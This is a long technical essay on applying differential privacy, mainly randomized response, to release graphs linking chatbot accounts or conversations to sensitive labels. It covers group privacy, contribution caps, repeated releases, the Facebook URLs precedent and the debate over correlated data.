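### Keeping every true edge

Edges and non-edges may also differ in sensitivity. Revealing that someone has asked about self-harm is usually worse than revealing that they have not. Karwa and colleagues suggest that in such cases it might make sense to keep every true edge (p = 1) and only add false ones, which would still provide deniability.

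But p = 1 makes ε infinite. The denominator of q/(1 − p) is zero, because a graph that contains the edge can never produce a release without it. Anyone who sees a non-edge in the release therefore knows that the account does not have the label. Karwa and colleagues take the infinite ε as a sign that the measure is too crude, since a released edge can be just as deniable as before.

They also noted that defenders of the worst-case measure value it because privacy losses add up predictably across releases, but that nobody had proved other measures lack this property. Acharya and colleagues later gave a definition with separate limits for "yes" and "no", and proved that these limits add up. They found that if only "yes" is sensitive, the best method is to keep every "yes" and change each "no" to "yes" with probability e^−ε.

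For a label that 200 of 10,000 accounts have, this reduces the typical error from 96 accounts to 76 at ε = 1. At ε = 3, the error falls only from 23.5 to 22.7.

In return, the company gives up all protection for non-edges, which can also be sensitive. For example, a missing "passed the age check" label might identify a child. Non-edges can also help an attacker find a particular person's row. Someone who knows three of a colleague's labels could safely rule out every row that lacks any of them. At ε = 3, only about one of the thousands of rows without those labels would show all three by chance. With equal flip probabilities, the colleague's own row would be missing at least one of the three 14% of the time, so the attacker could not safely rule out any row. At ε = 3, the small gain in accuracy does not seem worth this risk.

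### Checking the implementation

The proof describes an ideal algorithm, which the company's code may not match. NIST lists two common bugs in differentially private programs: adding the wrong amount of noise, and miscalculating how much one record can change a result. Randomized response avoids the second calculation, because each draw affects a single yes-or-no value, but programmers can still get the noise wrong.

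Software often stores a graph as a list of only the edges that exist, so one likely mistake is to apply randomized response only to that list. The code would then delete some true edges but never add a false one. Testing with invented records can reveal the problem before the code runs on real data. At ε = 3, a test graph of 10,000 accounts with no labels should come out with about 95,000 false edges. If it comes out empty, the code has skipped the non-edges.

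Kifer and colleagues also recommend running the code many times on neighbouring test datasets, which here could be two small graphs that differ in one edge. At ε = 3, a million runs on each graph should release that edge about 953,000 times from the graph that has it and 47,000 times from the one that does not. If the first count were clearly more than 20 times the second, that would show that the code breaks the guarantee.

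To check the flip rate, Kifer and colleagues suggest drawing a large sample, such as 10 million outcomes, and using a chi-squared test to see whether the observed counts fit the intended probabilities. At ε = 3, the exact flip probability is 4.74259%, so about 474,259 of the draws should be flips. Chance would move that count by more than 1,300 in only 5% of tests. The test would therefore detect a flip probability rounded to 4.7%, which gives about 470,000 flips and raises ε to 3.01. Any rounding should go upwards so that ε does not increase. *Picture the Epsilon* (2026), which tests privacy guarantees for images, stores the probability in its version of randomized response as a whole number out of 2^53, or about 9 quadrillion, which leaves almost no rounding error.

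The company should publish the intended flip probability but not the number of flips in the real release. If it announced that it had added 92,955 false edges and deleted 1,897 true ones, anyone could count the released edges and calculate the exact number of true edges. Someone who knew every true edge except possibly one could then tell whether that edge existed.

Even with the right flip rate, randomized response can fail if its random numbers are insecure. Computers usually generate these numbers from a starting number called a seed, and anyone who has the seed can repeat the flips and undo them. Kifer and colleagues say that programs should never save their seeds and should use a generator designed for cryptography. They consider the Mersenne Twister, the default in many statistical libraries, insecure for this purpose.

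They also warn that generators running in parallel need different seeds. Suppose two machines each process half the accounts from the same seed. The first account on each machine then gets the same flips, so the two released rows differ exactly where the true rows differ. Someone who knows one user's labels can use the released rows to work out the other's.

Generating enough good random numbers should be practical for a graph of this size. At eight bytes per possible edge, the graph of 10,000 accounts would need 16 megabytes of random data. Garfinkel and Leclerc (2020), in *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy*, estimated that the 2020 US census would need about 90 terabytes.

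Testers can also attack the code and estimate its privacy loss from their success. Arcolezi (2023), in *Revealing the True Cost of Locally Differentially Private Protocols*, built a tool that does this for methods that add noise to each record. *Picture the Epsilon* reports 4,320 results from two such tests of randomized response, and neither test found a privacy loss above the known value. In more than half of those results, however, the tests could not have found a violation even if one existed. Passing such tests does not prove that the code is private, so the company also needs someone to check the code against the proof.

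The company must choose the noise level without looking at the private data. If staff noticed that only 30 accounts had a label and lowered the noise for that label so they could measure it, the published flip probability would hint that the label was rare. Staff also cannot generate several noisy graphs and release the one that gives the most accurate estimates, because choosing it would require the true data. They can use invented data or public collections of conversations to choose the noise level.

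If a decision has to use the private data, it needs its own noise. Facebook included a web link in its release only if the number of public shares, plus a random number, was more than 100. A chatbot company could use a similar noisy cutoff to drop rare labels, but would have to add the privacy loss from the cutoff to its total.

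## Counting how much one user contributes

The flip probability limits what a release can reveal about one edge. The release can reveal more about a person who has more edges, and some people use chatbots far more than others.

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, worked with 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 volunteers, apparently the same collection that Zaman and Garimella used. The average is about 162 conversations per person, but heavy users raise it. Among the 1,057 people kept for analysis, the median was 75 conversations. A quarter had 24 or fewer, and a quarter had 208 or more. These figures are rough because Zaman and Hoque say they dropped only people with ten messages or fewer, yet the 195 people they dropped averaged about 121 conversations.

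Many of these conversations cover the same private matters. A language model detected personal health information in 21% of the conversations it checked, an average of 36 conversations per person. If a company labels each conversation separately, it will often record the same fact about someone dozens of times.

### How privacy losses add up across edges

A guarantee of ε for one edge becomes a guarantee of at most kε for k edges together. This rule is known as group privacy. To derive it, start with a graph x₀ that contains k edges belonging to one user, and remove them one at a time to get x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₖ. Each graph differs from the next in a single edge, so the definition of edge differential privacy applies at every step:

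Pr[M(x₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) × Pr[M(x₂) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[M(xₖ) ∈ S].

Randomized response reaches this limit exactly. In the ratio between a release's probabilities under x₀ and xₖ, all but k factors cancel, just as all but one cancel in the proof for one edge. If all k released values show an edge, each remaining factor is e^ε and the ratio is e^(kε). If the labels have different noise levels, their ε values add up, so an account with one label at ε = 1 and another at ε = 3 has a combined limit of 4.

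The limit grows quickly because ε is an exponent. At ε = 1, one edge can shift the odds by a factor of 2.7, and nine edges by a factor of about 8,100. With 75 edges, the limit is too large to be useful to the user.

### What each guarantee means for a user

Three guarantees can use the same flip probability but protect different things. The last column assumes a graph of accounts and 200 labels, with ε = 1 for every possible edge.

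| Guarantee | Neighbouring datasets differ in | Question it answers for a user | Limit on the privacy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge privacy | One edge | Can anyone tell whether I have this label? | 1 |
| k-edge privacy | Up to k edges | Can anyone tell whether I have this group of k labels? | k |
| User-level privacy | Everything one user contributed | Can anyone tell what I used the chatbot for? | 200, if my presence is already public |

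The limit of 200 is a worst case that compares an account with every label to an account with none. For an account with four labels, the limit is 4 when the alternative is an empty row and 8 when it is a row with four other labels. A company that promises user-level privacy must state a limit that holds for every row it might release.

Even then, randomized response does not hide that the account is in the dataset. *Applications of Differential Privacy in Social Network Analysis* (Jiang, Pei and colleagues, 2021) lists an intermediate guarantee, out-link privacy, which covers all the connections leading from one node but not the node's presence. When the list of accounts is public, randomized response can give a chatbot user at most this guarantee. To provide it at ε = 3 for a row of 200 labels, the company would need ε = 0.015 for each label. It would flip 49.6% of the values, and its estimate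 of how many of 10,000 accounts have a given label would typically be off by about 6,700.

Kifer and colleagues also describe guarantees that cover a period of time, such as everything a user did in one month. This could suit someone who used a chatbot heavily during a crisis and wants to hide that whole month. The company would still have to count how many edges a month can contain.

### Nine noisy copies of one fact

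Suppose a company uses ε = 1 to release a graph of conversations and labels, and one user has mentioned being HIV-positive in nine conversations. The company randomizes each of the nine edges separately. An attacker knows which nine conversations belong to the user and that either all or none have the HIV label.

For one conversation, the released value is wrong 26.9% of the time. With nine, the attacker can go with the majority, which is wrong only if the company has flipped at least five of them:

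Pr[wrong] = Σ (9 choose j) × 0.269^j × 0.731^(9 − j), for j from 5 to 9.

This comes to 6.5%. With 25 conversations, the majority would be wrong only 0.7% of the time.

The size of the majority matters too. If m of the nine released values show the label, the odds that the user is HIV-positive rise by a factor of e^(2m − 9). With seven of nine, that factor is 148, so an attacker who initially put the probability at 1% would raise it to 60%. A single released edge showing the label would raise it only to 2.7%.

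To limit the total privacy loss across all nine conversations to 1, the company would have to lower ε to 1/9 for each conversation and flip 47.2% of the values. But it rarely knows in advance how often a fact will recur, and the number differs between users.

The attack is harder if the release has no account numbers, because the attacker must first work out which conversations came from the same user. The formal guarantee must still cover an attacker who succeeds, perhaps because he saw some of the conversations on the user's screen or recognized an unusual combination of labels. Group privacy covers only the user's own edges, not what other people's conversations may reveal about the user.

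### Merging conversations into one edge

A graph of accounts and labels avoids the nine copies because it has only one edge between the account and the HIV label. At ε = 1, the released value for that edge is wrong 26.9% of the time, whether the user mentioned being HIV-positive once or ninety times.

The company has to merge the true values before it adds noise. If it randomized the nine conversations first and then gave the account the label whenever any noisy value was yes, 94% of accounts with nine innocent conversations would get the label by mistake.

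Merging does not help when one fact appears under several labels. The same user might also have labels for antiretroviral drugs, a clinic appointment and telling a partner about a diagnosis. If these labels nearly always occur together, four released edges at ε = 1 multiply the odds by up to 55. The company could replace them with one broad label, "discussed living with HIV", but researchers could then no longer tell requests about treatment from requests about relationships. Before choosing ε, the company should group labels that reveal the same fact and count the labels in the largest group.

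### Recognizing a whole row

An attacker who knows some of a person's labels can also look for the row that best matches those labels. Whether he finds the person's row depends on how many labels he knows, how common they are and how much noise the company added.

Suppose a release covers 1,252 accounts, and each label applies to half of them, independently of the other labels. An attacker knows which of four labels one user has. Each other row has a 1 in 16 chance of matching on all four, so about 78 other rows match. At ε = 3, the user's own row matches 82% of the time, but the attacker cannot tell it from the other matching rows.

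With 30 labels, the attacker can identify the user's row. The user's released row will have about 1.4 errors, while another person's row will differ from the user's true labels in about 15 places. If the attacker picks the closest match, he will be right more than 99% of the time. At ε = 1, the user's row typically has eight errors, and about ten other rows match at least as well.

It takes far fewer labels to identify someone when the labels are rare. In the earlier graph of 10,000 accounts, each of the 200 labels belongs to 2% of accounts on average. At ε = 3, someone who knows four of a colleague's labels would expect only 0.18 other rows to show all four, and the colleague's row would be the only match about two times out of three. At ε = 1, about 60 other rows would show all four, and the colleague's row would show them only 29% of the time. These calculations treat the labels as independent.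 Labels that often occur together would produce more false matches.

An attacker who finds a user's row still sees noisy data for the labels they did not already know. A released edge to a rare label, such as self-harm, is still probably false. But for a label that half the accounts have, the attacker would be right about 95% of the time at ε = 3.

Heavy users also stand out. At ε = 3, an account with 30 labels would appear to have about 37, while an account with four would appear to have about 13. Kifer and colleagues cite this as one reason protecting single actions is weaker than protecting users, even when the privacy parameters look similar.

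### Capping what each account contributes

A company can limit k by discarding part of a heavy user's data before adding noise. Kifer and colleagues give the example of keeping at most 1,000 actions per user, then adding enough noise to hide all 1,000.

In a graph of accounts and labels, the cap would limit the number of labels per account. Suppose the company keeps at most four, chosen at random if an account has more. Using ε = 0.75 for each possible edge then limits the privacy loss between any row and an empty one to 3, with a flip probability of 32%. For a label that 200 of 10,000 accounts have, the typical error rises from 23 accounts to 130. Central noise with the same cap and overall limit would have a typical error of about 2 accounts.

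Capping the number of conversations per account can discard most of the data. If the company kept ten per account from the collection that Zaman and Hoque analysed, it would keep at most 10,570 of the 179,057 conversations. It should choose the ten at random, because the first ten would show only how people start using a chatbot.

Caps also distort the results because they remove the most data from the people who contribute the most. Kifer and colleagues warn that these may be the people who most need privacy and whom researchers most want to study. They suggest dividing users into two groups at the cap and publishing private statistics for each. Rutter, Liu and Rahimian (2026), in *Differential Privacy for Network Connectedness Indices*, point to a similar problem with friendship data from the United Kingdom. The number of friends varies with socioeconomic status, so a low cap could substantially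 change estimates of how much people from different backgrounds mix. In a chatbot log, a cap of four labels could hide the accounts where self-harm, isolation and heavy late-night use occur together.

Like the noise level, the cap must not depend on the private data, so the company cannot set it by looking up how many conversations its users have. Kifer and colleagues recommend choosing the cap beforehand or estimating it with a method that is private at user level.

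A promise to protect "99% of users" depends on whom the company counts. Kifer and colleagues imagine adding 99 million inactive fake users to a dataset of one million real users. Every real user could then fall outside the protected 99%. Chatbot companies might create the same problem by accident if they count people who signed up, asked one question and never came back. The percentage should refer to people who used the chatbot during the period the release covers.

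### People with several accounts

All these limits apply to each account, not each person. Someone who asks about the same illness from a work account and a personal account has two edges to the same label, so the limit doubles for that person. Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova (2014) raised this problem in *RAPPOR* for a system Google used to collect statistics from its Chrome browser. People with several accounts or devices can take part more than once without realizing it, and reveal more than they expect.

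A company might be able to link a person's accounts through a phone number or payment card and merge their labels before adding noise. But linking a work account to a personal one creates a new sensitive record inside the company, and this method misses accounts that share no details. Random sampling provides most of the same protection with less intrusion. If a company releases 10,000 accounts out of 10 million and one of them belongs to a given person, the chance that a particular second account of theirs is also in the sample is only about 0.1%. This protection disappears if the company releases most of its accounts.

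Families and colleagues sometimes share an account. The account's labels then describe several people, and researchers cannot tell which of them asked the question.

### Releasing the data again

If a company publishes the same graph every quarter with fresh noise at ε = 1, the combined limit for each edge is 4 after a year. After nine releases, an attacker who takes a majority vote over them will be wrong about an unchanged edge only 6.5% of the time, as with the nine conversations.

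Erlingsson and colleagues illustrate this averaging attack with a question asked 100 times, where each answer is true with probability three quarters. If 75 answers are yes, the odds that the true answer is yes rise by a factor of 3^50. If the odds were even to begin with, the chance that the true answer is no falls to about 1 in 10^24.

To solve this, they store the first noisy answer and reuse it in place of the true one. An attacker who sees it repeatedly learns no more than he did the first time. *PriPeARL* (2018) describes LinkedIn's reporting system, which uses a similar method for totals. The system generates noise deterministically, so it can give the same answer to a repeated question, which prevents an attacker from averaging out the noise.

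Reusing noise creates two problems for a graph of accounts. The first is that anyone can link an account's records across releases by matching identical rows of 200 values, even if the company renumbers every account at random. With fresh noise at ε = 3, two copies of the same four-label row would differ in about 18 places and rows from two different accounts in about 24, so most rows would be hard to match.

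The other problem arises when the true value changes. Suppose the company reuses a noisy value until a user gains a label, then draws a new noisy value. Any change in the released value then proves that the true value has changed. At ε = 3, this would expose 91% of new labels with certainty. Reusing the original decision about whether to flip the edge would be worse, because every change in the true value would show up in the release.

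RAPPOR deals with the fingerprint by adding noise twice. Chrome stored one noisy version of each answer, then randomized that version again for every report. For homepages, the first layer replaced three quarters of the values with the result of a fair coin toss. Erlingsson and colleagues give an ε of 0.53 for a single report, and their formula gives a limit of 2.04 for any number of reports. About 14 million browsers reported each day, and a homepage had to appear in more than 14,000 of them for the analysis to detect it.

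*Frequency Estimation of Evolving Data Under Local Differential Privacy* (2022) explains that the second layer protects less as reports accumulate. The stored layer then provides the remaining protection, but its limit depends on the true value staying the same. Erlingsson and colleagues consider slow changes a minor problem, but warn that if values keep changing in a predictable way, the collector needs to add more noise or stop collecting. Their extreme example is a person who reports their age in days every day.

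Whether labels can disappear also affects what a repeated release has to protect. Raskhodnikova and Steiner, in *Fully Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Databases with Edge Differential Privacy*, distinguish between hiding one change to an edge and hiding every change to it. If edges can only appear, as with "has ever asked about self-harm", the two guarantees are the same. If the label means "asked about self-harm this month", the edge can appear and disappear many times. Hiding every change then requires considerably more noise, even when the company publishes only the total number of edges.

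Companies can also divide a fixed total ε between releases. Splitting an ε of 3 evenly across four releases leaves 0.75 for each, which means flipping 32% of the values each time. A simpler approach is to draw a new random sample of accounts for every release, excluding any account already sampled. Each edge then appears in only one release, and the company can use the full ε every time. Researchers could follow changes in the population but not in individual accounts, so they couldn't study whether people become more dependent on a chatbot over time.

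### Facebook's release of data on shared links

The closest large precedent is the 2020 release of data about 38 million web links that people had shared on Facebook. Facebook released the data with Social Science One, an academic group that approved researchers for access. King and Persily, who led the academic side, write in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that they had expected the work to take two months. It took twenty, largely because of negotiations over privacy and the law.

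The noisy counts showed how many people had viewed, clicked, liked or shared each link. *Facebook Privacy-Protected Full URLs Data Set* (Messing, DeGregorio and colleagues, 2020) lists breakdowns by month, country, age, gender and, in the United States, political leaning. Evans and King later provided methods to correct for the noise in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases* (2022). The dataset had no rows for individual users, so nobody could search it for a familiar combination of likes.

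Facebook protected single actions, such as one person liking one link. Kifer and colleagues, four of whom advised Facebook on the release, explain that existing software expected one row per user, and that merging everything a user had done into one row would have made these data useless. They call protection for single actions a "principled compromise" and urge organizations that use it to keep working towards user-level privacy.

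The compromise included a target for users. Facebook chose the noise so that, for each type of action, 99% of users had done little enough for the guarantee to cover all their actions of that type. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, on the blog Ted is writing things, gives the resulting limits:

| What the limit covers | Share of users | ε | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of a user's actions of one type | 99% | 0.41 | 0.00001 |
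| All of a user's actions of every type | 96.6% | 1.69 | 0.00001 |

The extra parameter, δ, is roughly the probability that the privacy loss exceeds ε. The other 3.4% of users had weaker protection, and the more active they were, the weaker it was. The "Ted is writing things" list notes that the documentation does not count the privacy loss from estimating the 99% threshold or from the noisy cutoff for rarely shared links.

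Facebook also merged repeated actions, so if someone liked the same link several times, it kept only the first like. A blog post, *the social science one facebook* (2020), objects that this removes the hyperactive users who matter most in studies of manipulation. The objection is sound, and it would also apply to a graph that records only whether an account has ever had a label.

The post also argues, less convincingly, that the noise protects links instead of people, because nobody could trace one anonymous like among 125 million American users. But some counts cover small groups, such as older women in a small country who liked an obscure link. Without the noise, someone who knew what everyone else in the group had done could subtract their likes from the count and learn whether the last person liked the link.

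Facebook's public explanation made the guarantee sound broader than it was. Nayak (2020), in *New privacy-protected Facebook data for independent research on social media's impact*, announced the release with a definition in which one individual joins or leaves the dataset, which is user-level privacy. Meta's *URL Shares FAQ* describes the guarantee more carefully, as deniability about having taken an action and only "a degree of" user-level privacy. A chatbot company should likewise state what its ε covers and how many users have few enough edges for that guarantee to cover everything they did.

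Facebook's limits would be hard to match with randomized response. To give every account with up to four labels an overall limit of 1.69, a company would need ε = 0.42 for each possible edge and would flip about 40% of the values. Among 10,000 accounts, the typical error in the count for one label would be 235 accounts, while the average label applies to only 200. Among a million accounts, the typical error would be about 2,350, and the average label would apply to 20,000. That would allow a rough estimate for a common label but not for a rare one.

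## Checking what one conversation reveals about another

Group privacy limits what an account's own edges can reveal together. But other people's edges can reveal a user's secret too, because colleagues work on the same projects, friends share chats and relatives ask about each other. Two conversations are linked if their contents are statistically dependent, so that knowing about one helps someone guess about the other. Randomized response flips every edge independently, which does not remove these links.

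### What the edge guarantee limits

Hehir and colleagues show that edge privacy does not, in general, limit what anyone can infer about a single edge, although researchers often describe it that way. Hay, Li and colleagues, who defined it in 2009, wrote that it "protects individual edges from being disclosed". Hehir and colleagues found similar claims in many later works, including papers by Karwa and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues.

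The definition limits how well a test can tell apart two fully specified graphs that differ in one edge. But an attacker faces this test only if he already knows every other edge. He then gains nothing from the noisy versions of those edges, since he had already used the true ones to guess the remaining edge before the release.

An attacker can learn more about an edge from the release when he knows less about the other edges beforehand. He can use the release to find out about those edges, then use them to infer the one he cares about.

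Hehir and colleagues illustrate this with an insect hive with two queens. An edge between two insects means that they cooperate. Every other pair cooperates with probability a if the queens cooperate, and with a lower probability b if they don't. Someone publishes only the total number of edges, with enough Laplace noise to hide any single edge.

With 100 insects, a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the 4,950 pairs will include about 2,970 edges if the queens cooperate and 1,980 if they do not. At ε = 1, the noise typically changes the total by about 1.4. Anyone who knows how the hive works can therefore tell from the total whether the queens cooperate.

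Randomized response would not hide whether the queens cooperate either. At ε = 1, the released graph would have about 2,704 edges if they cooperate and 2,246 if they do not, give or take 35. An attacker could therefore tell from the number of edges, even though the released value for the queens' own edge would be wrong 27% of the time.

In both cases, the edge guarantee makes the real hive hard to distinguish from one that differs only in the queens' edge. But this protects nothing the queens care about, because a hive with 2,970 edges and hostile queens would almost never occur.

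### Independent edges and limited dependence

The common description is correct if edges occur independently. Hehir and colleagues prove that, under this condition, edge privacy with a given ε limits inference about any single edge by the same ε. The edges do not have to be equally likely, so the result also holds for graphs with both rare and common labels.

Independence matters when an attacker wants to know whether one edge exists and is unsure about all the others. For each possible arrangement of the other edges, the release is at most e^ε times as likely with the edge as without it. The attacker averages these likelihoods, weighting each arrangement by its probability. If the edges are independent, the weights are the same whether or not the edge exists, so the average with the edge is also at most e^ε times the average without it. If they are dependent, the weights change, and the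 two averages can differ by a much larger factor.

For cases in between, Hehir and colleagues measure dependence with a number, α. It must be large enough that, for every edge and every arrangement g of the others,

Pr[others = g | edge present] ≤ e^α × Pr[others = g | edge absent],

and the same must hold with "present" and "absent" swapped. Inference about a single edge then has a limit of ε + α. For independent edges, α is 0. In the hive, it grows without limit as the number of insects grows.

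Suppose two colleagues each have a one-in-three chance of having a label. The chance that one has it is 60% if the other does and 20% if the other doesn't. The largest ratio is 60 ÷ 20, or 3, so α is ln 3, about 1.1. At ε = 1, the limit is 2.1, so the odds can shift by a factor of up to about 8.

The actual shift is smaller than this limit because α is calculated as if the company had published the second colleague's edge without noise. If the release shows the label on both accounts, the odds that the first colleague has it rise by a factor of 2.7 from his own edge and 1.5 from the second colleague's, for a combined factor of 4.1.

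But α has to account for the rest of the graph, so many modest links can make it large. If one account's label affected twenty colleagues this strongly, and the colleagues did not otherwise affect each other, α would be about 22.

Hehir and colleagues also give a formula for α in exponential random graph models, the kind that Karwa and colleagues fitted to their noisy graphs. In these models, the odds of an edge depend on the patterns it would complete, such as triangles. Suppose each contact that two accounts share adds 0.2 to the logarithm of the odds that they are connected. Among 10,000 accounts, two could share as many as 9,998 contacts. Because the formula has to cover this extreme, α is at least 1,000 and the limit is useless. The limit is more useful when each edge can affect only a few others.

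### Where chatbot logs contain links

A long task often runs over several conversations, because the user starts a new chat and pastes in a summary of the old one. If each conversation is a node, these links remain in the release. Their effect fades with distance. Suppose half of all conversations have a label, and each conversation has a 90% chance of matching the one before. At ε = 1, a released edge on the next conversation shifts the odds that the current one has the label by a factor of 2.2. The factor falls to 1.4 for an edge five conversations away and 1.1 for one ten away.

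Shared chats create closer links, because when someone continues a colleague's chat, both accounts hold the same messages and will probably get the same labels.

Colleagues on one project resemble each other even if they never share a chat. In *On Privacy and Confidentiality of Communications in Organizational Graphs*, Shafieinejad, Hasegawa and colleagues (2021) studied e-mails among 393 people at one organization. They drew an edge between any two people who had written to each other and recorded the words and word pairs in their messages. If a word appeared on one edge, it had a 27% chance of appearing on another edge that involved one of the same people. If it didn't appear on the first edge, the chance was 3%. If the accounts of project colleagues were as similar, then at ε = 3 a label released for one account would raise the odds that the label is true of a colleague by a factor of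 about 4. A label released for the colleague's own edge would raise those odds by a factor of 20.

Conversations from coordinated accounts are the most closely linked. If one person runs fifty accounts from the same script, the log contains fifty copies of the same facts. Safety researchers may want to find such groups, and a fraudster has a weak claim to privacy. But activists who follow the same security advice could produce the same pattern.

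### Three linked accounts

Suppose three people work on the same team, and an attacker knows that either all or none of their accounts have the label "discussed a data breach". Before the release, he puts the chance of a breach at 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. At ε = 3, one released edge multiplies the odds by e³, about 20, and raises the chance to 29%. If all three edges appear, they multiply the odds by e⁹, about 8,103, and raise the chance to 99.4%.

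If there was a breach, all three edges survive the noise 86% of the time, whereas without one they all appear by mistake only about once in 9,400 releases.

Here α is infinite, because the other two accounts cannot have the label if the first does not. But if the three accounts have no links to others, group privacy still limits the loss to 3ε, which is 9. A company can use whichever limit is lower.

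The attacker does not have to be sure that the accounts are connected. Suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance that they are unconnected, each with its own 2% chance of having the label. Seeing all three edges would still raise his confidence to 98%. Three unconnected accounts would seldom all show a label this rare, so the match is also evidence that they are connected.

Researchers can use the same reasoning to clean up noisy data. If they know which accounts belong to a team, they can replace the team's three released values with the majority value. At ε = 3, this reduces the error rate from 4.7% to 0.7%. The cleaned graph has the same ε for each edge but shows more accurately who has the label.

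An attacker has the same released data as a researcher, so he can use any model that recovers true edges. Researchers may make this easier by publishing findings about which accounts or labels go together. A company can ask researchers to publish estimated totals instead of recovered edges, but it cannot stop an attacker from running the model himself.

### People in someone else's conversations

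Links can also expose people who have never used the chatbot. Suppose a woman asks how to talk to her husband about his drinking, and her account gets the label "asked about a relative's drinking". The edge belongs to her account but mainly reveals something private about him. If he has no account, he has no node in the graph, and no count of edges per user includes him. User-level privacy would cover everything his wife contributed, but not what his mother and brother asked about him. If all three relatives' accounts showed the label at ε = 3, someone who knew the family could combine the three labels as in the team example.

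Genetic data has the same problem. *Differential privacy under dependent tuples*, a study of genomic privacy, found that an attacker could use similarities between relatives' genomes to infer sensitive facts about one person's genome from noisy answers. People cannot prevent this by withholding their own data. Likewise, the husband cannot prevent his wife's conversations from revealing things about him, and she has good reasons to ask for advice about her own marriage.

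The label "asked about a relative's drinking" points to the husband, while the broader label "asked about alcohol dependence" reveals less about him but could make his wife look like the one who drinks. If researchers do not need requests about other people, the company should leave those requests out. Otherwise, it should add more noise to their labels and count the relatives most likely to ask about the same person.

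### Measuring leakage through correlated labels

The links in these examples are strong by design. *The Hidden Cost of Correlation* (Jayawardana, Ulukus and colleagues, 2025) measures how much correlated attributes reveal about each other in real data: more than 200,000 face photographs described by 40 yes-or-no attributes, an income survey, 70,000 records from a heart disease study, and data from Australia's social services department.

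They added noise to each attribute separately, using randomized response, RAPPOR and three other methods. They then compared the probabilities of a noisy value of one attribute under two different true values of another. The leakage is the logarithm of the largest ratio between these probabilities, and is on the same scale as ε. For the two colleagues who each had a one in three chance of having a label, the leakage would be ln 1.5, or about 0.4.

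Jayawardana and colleagues copied each dataset 50 times to get enough noisy examples, and compared the results with 10,000 shuffled versions to rule out chance. Copying reduces the error from the random flips but adds no real people, so figures for rare combinations may still be unreliable.

At ε = 1, the leakage between two attributes could have been as high as 1, but for most pairs it was close to 0. In a comparison using the income survey, randomized response leaked more than the other four methods. Leakage tended to level off as the noise decreased. In the face data, the leakage about someone's gender from a noisy record of whether they wore a necklace stayed at about 2.4 once ε was above 6. Some men wear necklaces and many women do not, so even the true record would leave some doubt about gender.

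The leakage also depended on direction. Heart disease leaked 0.34 about cholesterol, while cholesterol leaked 0.18 about heart disease. An ordinary correlation coefficient is the same in both directions, so it cannot capture this difference. It can also miss serious leakage about rare labels.

Suppose one account in 10,000 has a rare label. All of those accounts also have a second label, as do 1% of other accounts. The correlation coefficient between the two labels is only about 0.1, but at ε = 1, the noisy second label leaks 0.98 about the rare one, almost as much as the rare label's own edge does. A company that checked only for high correlations would miss this leak.

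Jayawardana and colleagues prove that the leakage from a correlated attribute cannot exceed that attribute's own ε. They bound the total leakage by adding up the leakage from each attribute. In their test with three face attributes, this sum was only slightly higher than the leakage they measured for all three together.

Adding up the leakage from each pair can miss leakage from combinations. Suppose two classifiers each flag half of all conversations, independently of each other, and a third label records whether they disagreed. Neither verdict alone reveals anything about the third label, so both pairs have a leakage of 0, but the two true verdicts together determine it. At ε = 3, the two noisy verdicts together can shift the odds on the third label by a factor of 10.

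Because most pairs of labels leak little about each other, a company need not treat every pair as identical. In one test, Jayawardana and colleagues learned the correlations between 21 face attributes from a separate public collection of photographs. They could then set ε for each attribute about five times as high as if they had divided the total equally, with the same calculated limit on total leakage. But the test used attributes of single people, not messages copied between accounts. The average pair is also a poor guide to the leakage for a user whose labels are unusually closely linked.

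### The dispute over correlated data

Researchers have argued for years over whether dependence between records breaks differential privacy. Two critics, Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala, showed that a release can meet the definition and still reveal sensitive facts about someone. Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal went further, writing in *Dependence Makes You Vulnerable* (2016) that the guarantee assumes independent records.

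In one example, two people each have a number between 0 and 1, and the second person's number is half the first person's plus an unrelated random amount. A company publishes the sum with enough noise for a privacy loss of ε. That noise is based on changing only the first person's number, which moves the sum by at most 1. But when the first number goes from 0 to 1, the second also rises by 0.5 on average, so the sum moves by 1.5 on average. Someone who knows about the link can therefore learn as much as a privacy loss of 1.5ε would allow.

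Liu and colleagues also attacked real data from Gowalla, a service whose users recorded the places they visited. The data covered 6,969 users around three American cities and 47,502 friendships between them. The published data consisted of noisy centres of groups of users with similar location patterns. An attacker who knew about friendships could infer more about where a user went than one who knew every other user's locations but ignored the friendships.

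Saeidian, Oechtering and Skoglund (2025) proved in *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* that for any ε above 0, there is a dataset with correlated entries and a differentially private release that reveals almost as much about one entry as publishing that entry unchanged. The proof does not show that such cases are common.

Defenders reply that the guarantee is about the effect of a person's own data. Dwork took this view in 2006, writing that the presence of a person's data would not be the cause of any harmful disclosure. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) develops the view mathematically, using the example of Ada and her son Byron, who both answer a survey about a genetic disease. Changing only Ada's answer can shift the results by at most ε. But if Ada's genes had been different, Byron's might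 have been too, so both answers could change and shift the results by as much as 2ε. Differential privacy limits the effect of Ada's answer, but the results can reveal more about her genes through Byron's.

The privacy researcher Frank McSherry makes a similar distinction between "your secrets", which others can learn only if you share your data, and "secrets about you", which they might learn anyway. In comments on Mittal's blog post *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, he objected to the claim that the guarantee depends on independence. If a study finds that smoking harms health, people learn something about every smoker, including those who did not take part, and McSherry doubts that this should count as a violation of privacy.

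Liu replied in the same discussion that the measured leakage to an attacker who knows about the links stays above zero even when ε is zero. A release with ε = 0 contains no information about the data, so that part of the leakage must come from what the attacker already knows. The attack figures therefore do not show how much harm the release adds.

The defenders are right that the definition of differential privacy does not require edges to be independent, and that randomized response meets it however closely the edges are linked. But many people do expect a different kind of protection, as the critics say. Mittal replied to McSherry that system designers apply differential privacy without checking whether it protects the secrets that users care about.

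The defenders' reading is also harder to apply to chatbots. Ada can decide whether to answer a survey by asking what changes if her answer is included. A chatbot user does not decide whether to contribute one edge, and the edge may concern someone else too. The company decides whether to publish everyone's data at once, so if the team's three edges together expose a data breach, it matters little that no single edge did.

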